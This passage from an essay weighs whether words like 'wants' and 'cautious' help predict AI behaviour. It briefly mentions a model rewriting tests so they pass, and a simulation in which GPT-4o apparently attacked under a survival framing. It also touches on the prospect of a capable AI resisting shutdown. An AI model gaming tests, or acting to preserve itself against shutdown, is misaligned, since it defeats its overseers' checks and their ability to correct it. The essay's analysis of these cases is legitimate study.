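She believed biologists could handle this vocabulary as long as they didn't apply it to human beings, where it would regain its ordinary meaning. Keeping the ordinary meaning out is harder for people who write about AI, because AI systems answer questions in the first person and can say that they want things.

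### What the short words are good for

Mishra (2024), in *From Self-Driving Cars to Selfish Genes*, draws the same comparison between genes and AI after a ride in a self-driving Tesla. At a left turn across traffic, the car stopped, crept forward and seemed to look before it went, and Mishra couldn't find a way to describe this without words like "cautious". The AI Futures Project defends such language as "useful and predictive", and says that people in the leading laboratories use it routinely.

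Mental words are often useful. Telling a programmer that a model is trying to get its tests to pass is enough to warn them that it may rewrite the program, and perhaps the tests as well. A complete description of the network would be far longer and would help hardly anyone make the same prediction.

Predictions based on mental words fail when listeners assume something from human psychology that the system lacks. "Cautious" is a good guide to whether the Tesla will wait for a gap, but a poor guide to whether it will slow down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, as a cautious driver would because children chase balls. In the simulated world, "it wants to survive" predicted most of what GPT-4o did under the default prompt. Predicting that the other five models would attack as well would have been wrong every time, and the prediction failed for GPT-4o too once the prompt mentioned a game.

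Mental words are therefore most reliable in situations similar to those where people have already observed a system. The danger argument is mostly about situations nobody has observed, such as an attempt to shut down a machine more capable than its operators. Predicting what would happen then requires checking the conditions that step 4 depends on, starting with whether the machine's model includes the shutdown.
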